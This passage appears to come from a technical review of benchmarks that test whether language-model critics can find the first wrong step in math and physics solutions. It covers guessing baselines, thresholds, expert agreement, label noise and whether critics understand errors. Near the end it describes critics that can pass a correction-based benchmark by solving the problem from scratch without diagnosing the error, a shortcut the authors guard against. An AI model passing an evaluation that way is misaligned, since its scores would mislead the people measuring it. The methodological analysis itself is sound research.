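To get its best score on eight-step solutions, the guesser should flag about 74% of them. It then passes 26% of the clean ones, names the right step in about 9% of the erroneous ones, and scores about 14%. The best score is 19% with five steps and 10% with twelve. It is 50% with one step, because flagging an erroneous solution then always names the right step.

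Hard2Verify's solutions average 9.3 steps, so the best blind guess would score about 12%. The true figure would be slightly higher because solutions vary in length and short ones are easier to guess. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has a balanced F1 of 37.28, about three times what a guesser could get, although Pandit and colleagues describe it as performing well below random guessing. Llama-3.3-70B scores 2.50, below even the 12% baseline, because it almost never flags anything.

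A critic that guesses blindly can expect a balanced accuracy of at most 50%, which it gets by approving every solution. Each solution it flags instead lowers its expected score, unless that solution has only one step. If it flagged half of a set of nine-step solutions, it would score about 28%.

A guesser can also learn where errors tend to occur. Many first errors in ProcessBench come early, even in the Olympiad-level solutions, where they often fall in steps 1 to 5. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), whose solutions answer questions about sound recordings and average about six steps, has first errors concentrated around steps 2 and 3. But Hard2Verify's solutions tend to begin well and go wrong after a few steps.

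If a share *q* of first errors falls on the most common step, a guesser that always names that step replaces 1/*n* with *q*, and its best score becomes 2/(1 + 1/√*q*)². If a quarter of first errors fell on one step, it would score 22%, compared with 14% for picking evenly among eight steps. A guesser could also use solution length. In ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset, erroneous solutions average 8.6 steps and clean ones 7.4, so flagging the longer ones would raise its score slightly. Benchmark designers could measure how much these clues help by fitting such a guesser to some of the labels and testing it on the rest.

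### Near misses

Under exact matching, a critic that picks step 4 when the first error is in step 5 gets no more credit than one that reports no error. Yeadon and colleagues therefore sorted their critics' answers on erroneous solutions into four outcomes. Pooled over all eight critics, about 26% of answers named the right step, 21% named a later one, 15% named an earlier one and 38% missed the error altogether. A late answer may point to a consequence of the mistake, while an early one marks as wrong a step that the annotators had accepted. Balanced F1 treats all three kinds of failure the same way.

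An obvious remedy is to accept answers within a step or two of the label. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) includes this kind of score for a related task, finding the decisive mistake in a record of several AI agents working together. On one of its two datasets, its method's accuracy rises steadily as the window widens. Some of that rise is automatic, since a wider window still accepts every answer that a narrower one did. Agreement between judges also rises with a wider window. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), three frontier models looked for the error in the same solutions. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases, and they agreed to within one step in 74% and within two in 85%.

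To find out how much of such a rise is luck, Yeadon and colleagues compared each critic with a random version of itself, which flags the same solutions but picks the step at random. Allowing one step of tolerance usually gives this random version three winning steps instead of one. They then calculated a skill score,

skill = (*L* - *L*chance) / (1 - *L*chance)

where *L* is the share of errors located and *L*chance is the share that the random version would locate. Skill is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect localization.

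Accepting answers within one step of the labeled error raised the average share of errors located from 0.261 to about 0.372. The chance rate rose even more, from roughly 0.08 to 0.21 (figures implied by the published skill scores), so skill rose only from 0.199 to 0.201. When the critics also had the reference answer, skill was 0.306 for exact matches and 0.321 for matches within one step.

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the improvement in the raw score is not evidence that the critics were nearly right. That seems correct on average, but some near misses may still deserve credit. They found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error, and a critic that picks the one that isn't labeled has not failed in the same way as one that picks a step at random.

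Their random version is also equally likely to pick any step in the solution, whereas the real critics flagged early steps more often than late ones. A guesser that also favored early steps would be harder to beat. Yeadon and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison, because they made the same assumption for both tolerances. It could still matter a little, since favoring early steps might not raise both chance rates equally.

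The share of errors located is also a weak measure on its own, because a critic can raise it just by flagging more solutions and locating some errors by luck. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the critic with a random version that flags the same number of solutions. Balanced F1 discourages it by penalizing false alarms on clean solutions.

### From step scores to an index

A process reward model's answer is the first step it marks as wrong or scores below a threshold, or -1 if there is no such step. Models trained to classify steps as right or wrong need no threshold, but researchers have to choose one for the others.

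If a model gives four steps the scores 0.97, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.30, its answer is step 3 with a threshold of 0.5, step 2 with a threshold of 0.8, and -1 with a threshold of 0.2. The same scores can therefore produce a hit or a miss, depending on the threshold someone else picked.

Raising the threshold produces more flags, so accuracy on clean solutions falls. Accuracy on erroneous solutions rises at first because the model misses fewer errors, then falls as it starts flagging sound steps before the real mistake. *FreePRM* (2025) reports this pattern for its own model, with balanced F1 highest at a threshold of 0.9 and dropping sharply above that.

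The threshold has to come from somewhere, and research teams have used different data to set it:

- Zheng and colleagues chose the value that gave the best balanced F1 on ProcessBench's grade-school subset and applied it to all four subsets.
- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the MATH subset.
- For *LSR-Ben*, the researchers set a separate threshold for each domain, using a set of development examples from that domain.
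- Pandit and colleagues tuned on 100 randomly chosen solutions from Hard2Verify. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the one that did best across their three tasks, which also include judging every step.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the grade-school subset to choose both the scoring method and the threshold. One of its methods accepts a step only if the change in reward from the end of the previous step to the end of that step is above the threshold.

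A threshold tuned on easy problems may work poorly on hard ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave Skywork-PRM-7B the best threshold for each subset, its balanced F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1. Almost all of the gain came from clean solutions, where its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.1%. They treat these figures as an upper bound because they chose the thresholds using the same labels they used for scoring. The main result for the grade-school subset also relies on a threshold chosen this way, so it slightly overstates the performance of models that need a threshold.

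Tuning also seems to have reduced the Hard2Verify test set for most of the process reward models. Their published percentages are consistent with 18 clean and 82 erroneous solutions, presumably the 100 that the team had not used for tuning. With only 18 clean solutions, each one changes *b* by more than five percentage points. The prompted critics' percentages are consistent with all 200 solutions, so small differences between the two kinds of checker are not reliable.

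### How the question is put

Critics that answer in words need no threshold, but the form of the request affects their scores. Pandit and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the index of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, with one that asked for a yes or no on every step. For the second prompt, a program took the first "no" as the answer. On the task of finding the first error, the second prompt raised gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1 from 45.28 to 57.75 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.46 to 62.78, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.18 to 33.55.

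Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a critic inspect each one more closely, which helps the stronger models and can hurt weaker ones. The two accuracies behind the scores point to a different explanation for some of the changes. They can be worked out from the published results:

| Critic | Errors located, index prompt | Errors located, every-step prompt | Clean passed, index prompt | Clean passed, every-step prompt |
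|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 68% | 79% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 51% | 52% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 52% | 90% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 30% | 20% | 88% | 98% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20B improved because they raised fewer false alarms, while their ability to locate errors hardly changed. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted more error-free solutions, but it had raised few false alarms to begin with, and it located a third fewer errors. Only GPT-5 clearly improved at both locating errors and accepting error-free solutions.

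The choice of mean also affects which prompt looks better. The every-step prompt raised balanced accuracy for 19 of the 23 critics but balanced F1 for only 12. Seed-OSS-36B's balanced accuracy fell only from 59.24 to 58.94, while its balanced F1 fell by more than 11 points. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each critic. That is sensible for someone who wants the best critic available, but a ranking based on a single prompt partly measures how well that prompt suits each critic.

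Asking about each step in a separate request tends to lower accuracy on clean solutions. When Tyen and colleagues tested this with models from 2023, showing them the solution only up to the step in question, accuracy on clean solutions was considerably lower than with a single question about the whole solution. They think the likely reason is that each extra request is another chance for a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently each time, it will pass a clean ten-step solution only about 60% of the time.

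Most of the solutions Tyen and colleagues used contain an error, so this drawback did not show in overall accuracy. GPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 39.80% when the team asked one question about the whole solution to 52.87% when they asked a yes-or-no question about each step. When they also had GPT-4 reason before each yes or no, its accuracy rose from 65.33% to 90.67% on tracking shuffled objects but fell from 67.67% to 10.33% on logical deduction.

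Yeadon and colleagues found that newer critics also did worse when they saw one step at a time, locating 19.6% of errors exactly, compared with 26.1% when they read the whole solution. The team warns that this test changed several things, including hiding the later steps and asking for more verdicts. Without the conclusion, a critic loses a useful clue that something has gone wrong.

How a critic indicates the error also affects its score. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models were worse at quoting the exact words where a solution went wrong than at giving a step number. A program also has to extract the number from the reply, and some replies do not follow the required format. To check whether leaving those replies out had distorted its results, the same paper counted both ways and got similar overall rates, 65.1% and 62.6%.

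Finally, a score depends on how many times the critic answers. Zheng and colleagues took eight answers from each open model and used the most common index. For GPT-4o they used one answer, produced by choosing the most likely next word each time. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 over the four subsets. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 with voting, but 49.1 with a single answer produced the same way as GPT-4o's. Voting made much less difference to some other models, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 46.7 on OlympiadBench with voting and 46.0 without.

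## How far do experts agree on where the first error is?

People agree almost perfectly on the first error when a model sorts a short list of words, but on hard physics problems they agree on the exact step about half the time or less.

### From word lists to Olympiad problems

Tyen and colleagues measured agreement on BIG-Bench Mistake with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

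alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On the four tasks that people labelled, alpha ranged from 0.979 for word sorting to 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects. Even at 0.979, annotators disagreed about a fiftieth as often as chance would predict. The team picked tasks with unambiguous mistakes, so these figures are close to a best case.

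Agreement is much lower in mathematics, even among the doctoral-level experts who labelled ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues report how many experts it took before three gave the same label:

| Source of problems | Erroneous: first three agreed | Erroneous: needed a fourth | Erroneous: needed a fifth | Clean: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
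| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less as the problems get harder. They also always agree less on erroneous solutions than on correct ones, partly because experts who reject a solution must choose the same step to agree, while those who accept it can only give one label, -1.

The table overstates how often the experts agreed because it covers only the solutions that the team kept. Across all four sources, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of those. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because no three of the five experts agreed, so the first three agreed on only about 46% of the full set. The experts also had reference solutions to help them.

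The disagreements also seem to cluster in particular solutions. The share of Omni-MATH's erroneous solutions that needed a fourth expert is consistent with each expert having about a 13% chance of departing from the final label. If that chance were the same for every solution, about 6% of them would have needed a fifth expert, but 26.6% did. So experts probably agree almost completely on many solutions and disagree widely on a smaller group.

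Agreement was higher in other datasets, but the labelling and sampling methods may have raised the figures. In the nine domains of LSR-Ben, all three annotators agreed on 72.0% to 92.1% of the solutions kept. Sun and colleagues credit this partly to their procedure, in which annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons and could change their labels. In *AudioProcessBench*, two people agreed on more than 95% of error positions in a sample of 200 solutions, but the sample included only easier cases, where two AI annotators had already agreed about every step.

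### Hard physics

Yeadon and colleagues give the most detailed account of experts disagreeing about a first error. They began with the 228 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and kept the 99 that needed no images, had an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. They used nine in a pilot and later dropped 11 more, some because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. Three frontier models each answered the remaining 79 questions once, which gave 237 solutions.

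For the pilot, the lead author labelled nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 more. The team compared their labels in pairs:

| Question | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step has the first error, to within one step? | 64.3% |
| Which step has the first error, exactly? | 43.4% |

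The annotators also rated how coherent each solution was and classified its error. The team dropped both questions because nearly every solution got the same coherence rating and most errors fell into just two categories. The team kept the question about the first wrong step, even though two trained annotators usually disagreed on it.

The team collected two sets of labels in the main study. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Nearly always, only one physicist labelled each solution, so these labels can't show how often two physicists would agree. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every solution, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 then made its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange.

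The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Correcting the 51.4% for chance, as alpha does, gives about 0.43, less than half the value Tyen and colleagues found for word sorting.

Disagreement is mostly about which step is the first wrong one, since yes-or-no verdicts on whether a proof is correct are fairly consistent even for advanced material. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compares people's verdicts on proofs in six areas of mathematics with a model's. The people and the model agreed 85.9% of the time overall, with little variation between areas.

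The physics study's lead author decided the final labels. When the physicists and models disagreed, the lead author judged the proposed labels without knowing which side each had come from. This protects against favouring either side, but it leaves the hardest cases to one person. For 63 solutions there was no physicist's label, so their final labels rest on the models' debate and the lead author's judgement.

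The lead author decided 42 of the 237 labels. These were 16 of the 24 labels for solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error, and 26 of the other 213. Those 24 solutions matter most for testing whether a critic can find an error without a wrong answer to alert it. Yeadon and colleagues warn that having the reference answer available may have made subtle errors in such solutions easier to miss.

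The lead author also consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 for the rulings, and accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions. Fable 5 was later one of the critics in the study, but leaving it out did not change the central conclusion.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are about how much a solution has to justify. In a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out. Pandit and colleagues' annotators objected that the solution should have spelled out the estimate it used and its choice of *n*. Another mathematician might have accepted the appeal to the theorem as routine shorthand. The annotators also found a missing case in the same step, so the step was wrong anyway.

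Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the physics pilot. A model might try conservation of energy, find that it doesn't help and switch to another method. Some readers will call the first attempt a mistake, and others will consider it sensible. The team settled on a rule that an abandoned approach is not an error, but a false statement made while trying it is, even if nothing later depends on that statement.

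When a solution makes several claims at once, an annotator may check the important one and skip the rest. One physics question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it had passed through a slab whose properties changed over time. The model got the amplitude right but described the wave with the wrong phase. This is an error under the study's rules, which count false side remarks, but a physicist checking only the amplitude could easily miss it.

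Two adjacent steps can both be defensible choices for the first error. In an invented example, a solver decides in step 4 to treat a swinging rod as a point mass at its far end, then in step 5 writes the rod's moment of inertia as *ML*² instead of *ML*²/3. One expert will mark step 4 as the first error because the approximation is bad. Another will mark step 5 because step 4 only states a plan and step 5 contains the first false equation. The experts agree about the physics, but exact matching counts their labels as a disagreement.

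Sometimes the reference answer is at fault. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or unphysical. Of the 79 questions they kept, 14 needed a corrected answer. The answer to another question, about metal fatigue, depended on an assumed maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer used 10⁷, although 10⁶ is equally standard. An annotator who trusted that answer would look for an error in a correct solution that used 10⁶.

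This makes one reassuring figure from ProcessBench harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that in fewer than 1% of solutions, the final answer didn't match the reference but the experts found no error. The figure could be that low because the reference answers were nearly all right, or because experts who had been told that an answer was wrong kept looking until they found a step to mark as wrong.

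### The same solution can have several correct labels

Other disagreements would remain even if every expert were perfectly careful, because the datasets define the first error differently. For example, a missing justification can be an error in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify but not in the physics study.

Two recent projects on mathematical proofs use other definitions of the first error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks annotators for the first *fatal* error, one that invalidates the whole argument or stops it from proving the intended result. They list *recoverable* errors separately, including notation slips and small gaps in justification. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof "mathematically unreliable".

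A hypothetical proof has three flaws. Step 2 uses a true lemma without giving the short proof the lemma needs. Step 4 gets a sign wrong in a remark that nothing later uses. Step 6 makes an invalid deduction that the conclusion depends on.

| Definition | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: any error, including a missing justification that matters | 2 |
| Pandit and colleagues: any error or insufficient support | 2 |
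| Yeadon and colleagues: first false claim | 4 |
| *AdvancedMathBench*: first fatal error | 6 |
| *FaithSieve*: first step that makes the proof unreliable | 2 or 6 |

Each definition has a reasonable purpose. Pandit and colleagues modelled theirs on mathematics competitions, where a proof has to be complete to get full marks. Yeadon and colleagues wanted to spare annotators from judging how much each error mattered, which they considered less reliable. In the example they gave annotators, step 2 uses a fall height of 2*R* instead of the *R* given in the problem. The label is 2, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number.

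The definition in *AdvancedMathBench* is closer to what a reader of a proof usually wants to know, but annotators have to judge how serious each flaw is. They flag uncertain cases for discussion. A proof with only recoverable errors gets the label -1, so a critic scored on this label alone would be penalized for correctly reporting one of those errors.

A critic can only follow a definition of an error that it has been given. Yeadon and colleagues gave their critics the same rules they used for the labels. Pandit and colleagues did not tell their critics in the prompts that a correct claim with too little support counts as wrong. They found that an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, kept accepting claims that the annotators considered under-justified, and concluded that critics like it are too generous.

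The complaint is fair for one of the two examples, where a solution proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as generally true. That is a logical error by any standard. But the other complaint, about Weyl's theorem, is partly about how much explanation a proof should include, and the critic had no instructions on that. Some of the critic's low score may come from applying a more lenient rule than the annotators did.

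### What happens when disputed solutions are discarded

Discarding disputed solutions probably removes a large share of the gaps in justification, abandoned approaches and errors that emerge over two steps. Simple miscalculations are more likely to remain. A critic that is good at arithmetic but poor at judging whether an argument is complete could therefore score better on the benchmark than it would on the full set of solutions.

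Discarding disputed solutions could raise a critic's score considerably. Suppose 30% of solutions are disputed, and a critic gives the label that a panel of experts would eventually settle on for 80% of the clear solutions and 40% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy on the full set is 68%, but it would score 80% on a benchmark that discards the disputed solutions. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can score a critic on solutions that have no label.

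Researchers can drop disputed cases before or after solutions are labelled. Uesato and colleagues removed grade-school problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. For their validation set, they also collected duplicate labels and settled the disagreements themselves, which keeps hard cases but relies on the researchers' judgement.

Another option is to keep the disputed solutions and publish every expert's vote. A critic could then get full credit on clear cases and partial credit for choosing a step that only some experts chose. Lightman and colleagues did something similar in their screening test for labelers, where the answer key could accept more than one defensible judgement.

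### What a perfect critic could score

A perfect critic would not score 100 if some of the labels were wrong. Suppose the label is wrong for a share *e* of the solutions labelled erroneous and a share *f* of those labelled clean. A critic that always gave the true answer would have an accuracy of 1 - *e* on the first group and 1 - *f* on the second, so its balanced F1 would be

2(1 - *e*)(1 - *f*) / (2 - *e* - *f*)

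With *e* at 10% and *f* at 5%, this comes to about 92. A critic could score higher only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

The best way to estimate *e* and *f* would be for new experts to relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. There seems to be no published audit like this for ProcessBench or PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues required labelers to reach at least 75% agreement to qualify, but we can infer little about the average label from that minimum. Pandit and colleagues don't report how often Hard2Verify's annotators agreed.

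ProcessBench's agreement figures allow a rough comparison between critics and human experts. A critic that copied the label of one expert, chosen at random from those who labelled each solution, would match the final label every time if the first three experts agreed, three times in four if a fourth was needed, and three times in five if a fifth was. On Omni-MATH, it would be right on about 83% of the erroneous solutions and 94% of the clean ones, for a balanced F1 of about 88. On GSM8K, its balanced F1 would be about 94.

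A new expert would probably score lower, because the copied experts helped decide the labels they are compared with. A critic that scores above 88 on Omni-MATH agrees with the labels more often than the experts who made them did. Its remaining errors then need to be read one by one, because some may be the annotators' mistakes.

For the physics solutions, the ceiling is probably even lower. Yeadon and colleagues rescored their critics on the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models all chose the same step as the final label. The average share of errors located rose from 26.1% to 38.2%. If the whole difference came from bad labels that no critic matched, about a third of the step labels would be wrong. The true share is probably smaller because, as the team points out, errors everyone agrees on tend to be clearer and easier to find. A sample of 19 is also too small to give a precise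 estimate.

### When noisy labels can still rank critics

Wrong labels lower every critic's score, but the scores can still rank critics in the right order. Suppose 20% of the labels on erroneous solutions are wrong, and every critic matches a wrong label 5% of the time. A critic that truly locates 80% of first errors will score 65%, and one that locates 60% will score 49%. The better critic still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, so it takes a larger benchmark to distinguish them.

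The physics study provides some support for this. Yeadon and colleagues tested critics under four conditions, which ranged from having no reference answer to receiving a certified one after they had committed to a verdict. The average share of errors located rose from each condition to the next, both on the full set of labels and on the 19 agreed solutions. The noise therefore did not reverse the effect of giving critics more information, though this doesn't show that the labels rank individual critics correctly.

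The argument depends on wrong labels affecting every critic equally, and they won't if one critic makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose critic A locates 70% of errors and matches 5% of the wrong labels, while critic B locates 66% and matches half of the wrong labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, A appears to locate 57% of errors and B about 63%, so the weaker critic scores higher. This could happen when models help make the labels. Fable 5 belongs to the same model family as Claude Opus 4.8, which helped label the physics solutions, so it may have been more likely than other critics to match any mistakes Opus 4.8 made.

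Rankings are also less reliable among the strongest critics. Nearly all of them will find the obvious errors, so their scores will differ mainly on hard solutions, where experts agree least and the labels are probably worst. A critic that uses a different definition of an error will also lose points, and collecting more solutions won't help, because the critic will lose points at the same rate on every new batch.

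Label noise can also change how critics rank on balanced F1, because labels are probably wrong more often on erroneous solutions than on clean ones. With perfect labels, a cautious critic that locates 50% of errors and passes 90% of clean solutions has a balanced F1 of about 64, as does a stricter critic that locates 90% of errors and passes 50% of clean solutions. If 20% of the labels on erroneous solutions and 5% of those on clean ones are wrong, and neither critic ever matches a wrong label, the cautious critic scores 54.5 and the stricter one 57.2. The noise breaks the tie in favour of the critic that raises more false alarms.

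## Does naming the right step show that the critic understood the error?

A critic can match a correct label and still be wrong about what the mistake is. Zeng and colleagues give an example from Claude 3 Sonnet. Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't turn up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. The solution is a short program:

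- Step 1: the no-show share is 1/4.
- Step 2: there are 16 invited guests.
- Step 3: the number of bags needed is 16 × 0.75, which is 12.
- Step 4: the total number of bags is the no-show share plus the bags needed.
- Step 5: the cost is that total times $2.

Step 4 is the first error. It adds a share of guests to a number of bags and gets 12.25, so the program returns $24.50 instead of $24. Claude identified step 4 as the error, but said the solution should have subtracted the 1/4 from the number of guests before multiplying by 0.75. That correction gives 11.8 bags, because it makes the same kind of mistake by subtracting a share from a headcount, and it allows for the absent guests twice.

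Tang and colleagues found similar cases in ProcessBench while testing SCRIT, their method for training a critic on critiques it wrote itself. In a problem about handshakes, a critic named the labelled step but misunderstood the graph theory, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a geometry problem with perpendicular medians, another critique named the labelled step but contradicted itself and missed that the solution had misapplied the Pythagorean theorem. A third misread an error in summing a finite geometric series and gave its own wrong total, 2047/2048.

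A critic can name the right step without understanding the error. It may guess, or notice that something looks odd, such as a quarter of a gift bag. It may also solve the problem itself and pick the first step where the numbers differ from its own, which shows where the solution went wrong but not why.

### How often the reason is wrong

MR-GSM8K can measure this because its annotators wrote down the reason for each first error as well as its position. A critic has to give a verdict on the solution, the first wrong step and the reason. Zeng and colleagues mark the reason only if the verdict and step are right, and they combine the three results in one number:

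MR-Score = *w*₁ · max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ · ACC(step) + *w*₃ · ACC(reason)

ACC(step) is the accuracy on erroneous solutions, as in balanced F1. ACC(reason) is the share of erroneous solutions for which the critic gets both the step and the reason right, so it can never be higher than ACC(step). MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the critic's verdicts match the true ones:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* - *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

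Here *TP* is the number of clean solutions passed, *TN* the number of erroneous ones rejected, *FP* the number of erroneous ones passed and *FN* the number of clean ones rejected. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than random. The formula counts negative values as 0.

The team chose the weights to spread the models' scores widely, taking the difficulty of each task into account. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published scores. With those weights, naming the right step but giving a wrong reason adds less than half as much to the score as getting both right.

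The results below are from 2024, and all of these models are far weaker than today's best. The critics were given no worked examples. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Critic | Clean solutions passed | Step right | Step and reason right | Reason right, if step right | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 95% | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 84% | 49.4 |
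| DeepSeek-V2 | 60.1% | 26.8% | 23.8% | 89% | 37.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 79% | 29.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 66% | 27.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3% | 30.6% | 20.3% | 66% | 21.3 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 11.3% | 32.9% | 18.0% | 55% | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2% | 29.1% | 15.0% | 52% | 5.8 |

Phi-3 ranks third at finding the first wrong step, ahead of DeepSeek-V2 and both Claude models. But when it names the right step, it gives a wrong reason almost half the time, and it drops to sixth when the reason must also be correct. GPT-4-Turbo's score hardly falls with this added requirement.

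The second column explains much of the difference. Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B rejected nearly every solution, including the clean ones. When such a critic names the labelled step by luck, it is unlikely to have a good reason. The same three critics rank highest in the reason column and on balanced F1, which penalises false alarms. So a critic with a high balanced F1 is less likely to name the right step for a bad reason than one that only locates many errors.

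False alarms don't fully explain why critics name the right step but give a wrong reason. Claude 3 Haiku accepted more error-free solutions than GPT-4-Turbo, yet it gave a wrong reason for a third of the first errors it located correctly.

### Having a model grade the reasons

Someone has to decide whether the critic's reason matches the annotator's. Zeng and colleagues asked their annotators to explain each error fully and mention every reasonable way to describe it, so that another person could quickly compare their explanation with the critic's. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to make the comparison, which brings back the model grader that first-error scoring was supposed to remove.

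With a human note to compare against, the grader has an easier job than one that must find the error itself, and circularity should be less of a problem. The team tested it on 1,668 reasons that people had also marked. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the people 82% of the time. A grader that accepted every reason would have agreed about 62% of the time, judging by the manual counts for the critics in the test. These are the counts for the four strongest, out of 1,573 erroneous solutions:

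| Critic | Right step | Reason right, according to people | Reason right, according to GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 732 |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 224 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned to find errors | 327 | 99 | 139 |
| GPT-3.5 | 179 | 73 | 73 |

Claude 2 and the fine-tuned Llama 2 correctly identified the first wrong step almost equally often, 331 and 327 times. People accepted 185 of Claude's explanations but only 99 of Llama's, a difference that a benchmark comparing only step numbers would not have measured.

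GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes mostly favoured the critics, some more than others. It accepted 8% more of GPT-4's reasons than people did, 21% more of Claude 2's and 40% more of the fine-tuned Llama's. Zeng and colleagues point out that the final MR-Scores barely changed, from 0.105 to 0.118 in Llama's case. This is partly because the grader affects only one of the three terms in the score. GPT-4-Turbo also appears to have marked the reasons in the larger set of results, including its own, so its figure of 95% is probably too high. People accepted 82% of the reasons GPT-4 gave for correctly located errors.

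Asking the critic for an error category instead of a reason would remove the need for a grader, since a program can compare two categories. For *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled every step of 2,400 solutions to science problems as right or wrong and sorted the errors into seven types, such as reasoning errors, numerical slips and misread diagrams. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a step was right 85.10% of the time, but correctly identified the type of error only 44.89% of the time.

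The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Only 21.6% of the steps contain errors, so a critic that approved every step would score 78.4% on the first measure. The second measure apparently covers only the erroneous steps, and a critic that misses an error also fails to name its type. Comparing two open models is fairer. InternVL2.5-38B and Qwen2-VL-72B scored about the same on judging whether steps were correct (78.85% and 77.93%), but Qwen identified the error type about twice as often (33.87% versus 17.12%).

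A category also gives very little information about a mistake. "Reasoning error" is the most common type in the benchmark, so a critic that chose it for every error would often be right. In Christina's problem, Claude could have chosen the right category and still given the same bad advice.

### Asking for a correction that works

If a critic understands a mistake, it should be able to fix it. A program can check the corrected solution's final answer, so testing this requires neither a grader nor a human note. Tang and colleagues added this test to ProcessBench after finding the handshake case and others like it. They require a critic to name the right step and also produce a corrected solution that works.

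At the same time, they changed a second rule to accept any step within one step of the label, because two adjacent steps can both be defensible choices.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest critics at the time, scored 53.0 on OlympiadBench and 38.6 on Omni-MATH under the new rules, down from the 87.2 and 82.4 that Zheng and colleagues had reported under the original ones. The wider window can only have raised o1-mini's score, so it can't explain the drop. The obvious cause is the need for a working correction, though the prompts also differed in that only one asked for a correction.

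It would be a mistake to conclude that o1-mini misunderstood half of the errors it had located. To pass, it had to finish an Olympiad problem correctly, and a person can see why a proof fails without being able to complete it. How well o1-mini solves such problems unaided is therefore relevant. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, an earlier benchmark from largely the same team, measured this for o1-mini and for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on problems from three of the same sources:

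| Source of problems | o1-mini: solved unaided | o1-mini: score with correction required | Qwen2.5-72B: solved unaided | Qwen2.5-72B: score with correction required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 88.0 | 96.7% | 68.9 |
| MATH | 81.3% | 81.1 | 82.5% | 50.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 49.4% | 53.0 | 44.2% | 25.5 |

The close match for o1-mini is partly a coincidence, because the two benchmarks selected problems differently and one column is a percentage of problems while the other is a balanced F1. It still suggests that o1-mini was failing mainly on problems it couldn't solve. Qwen scored far below its ability to solve the problems, so it had trouble either finding the errors or repairing them, even on problems it could solve. The rule seems to be a reasonable test of understanding on easy problems, but it increasingly tests problem-solving as the problems get harder.

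Solving problems and locating errors are fairly separate skills. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on two sets of erroneous solutions and checked whether they were better at locating errors in problems they could solve. The correlation was weak, below 0.2 for every model and prompt. So a critic can fail the correction test even after diagnosing the error well.

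A critic can also pass without diagnosing anything if it ignores the faulty solution and solves the problem from scratch. *RealCritic* is especially vulnerable to this because it scores a critique only by whether the correction reaches the right answer and doesn't require the critic to identify a wrong step. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut. They adjusted their prompt to discourage it and added a check for critiques that took it.

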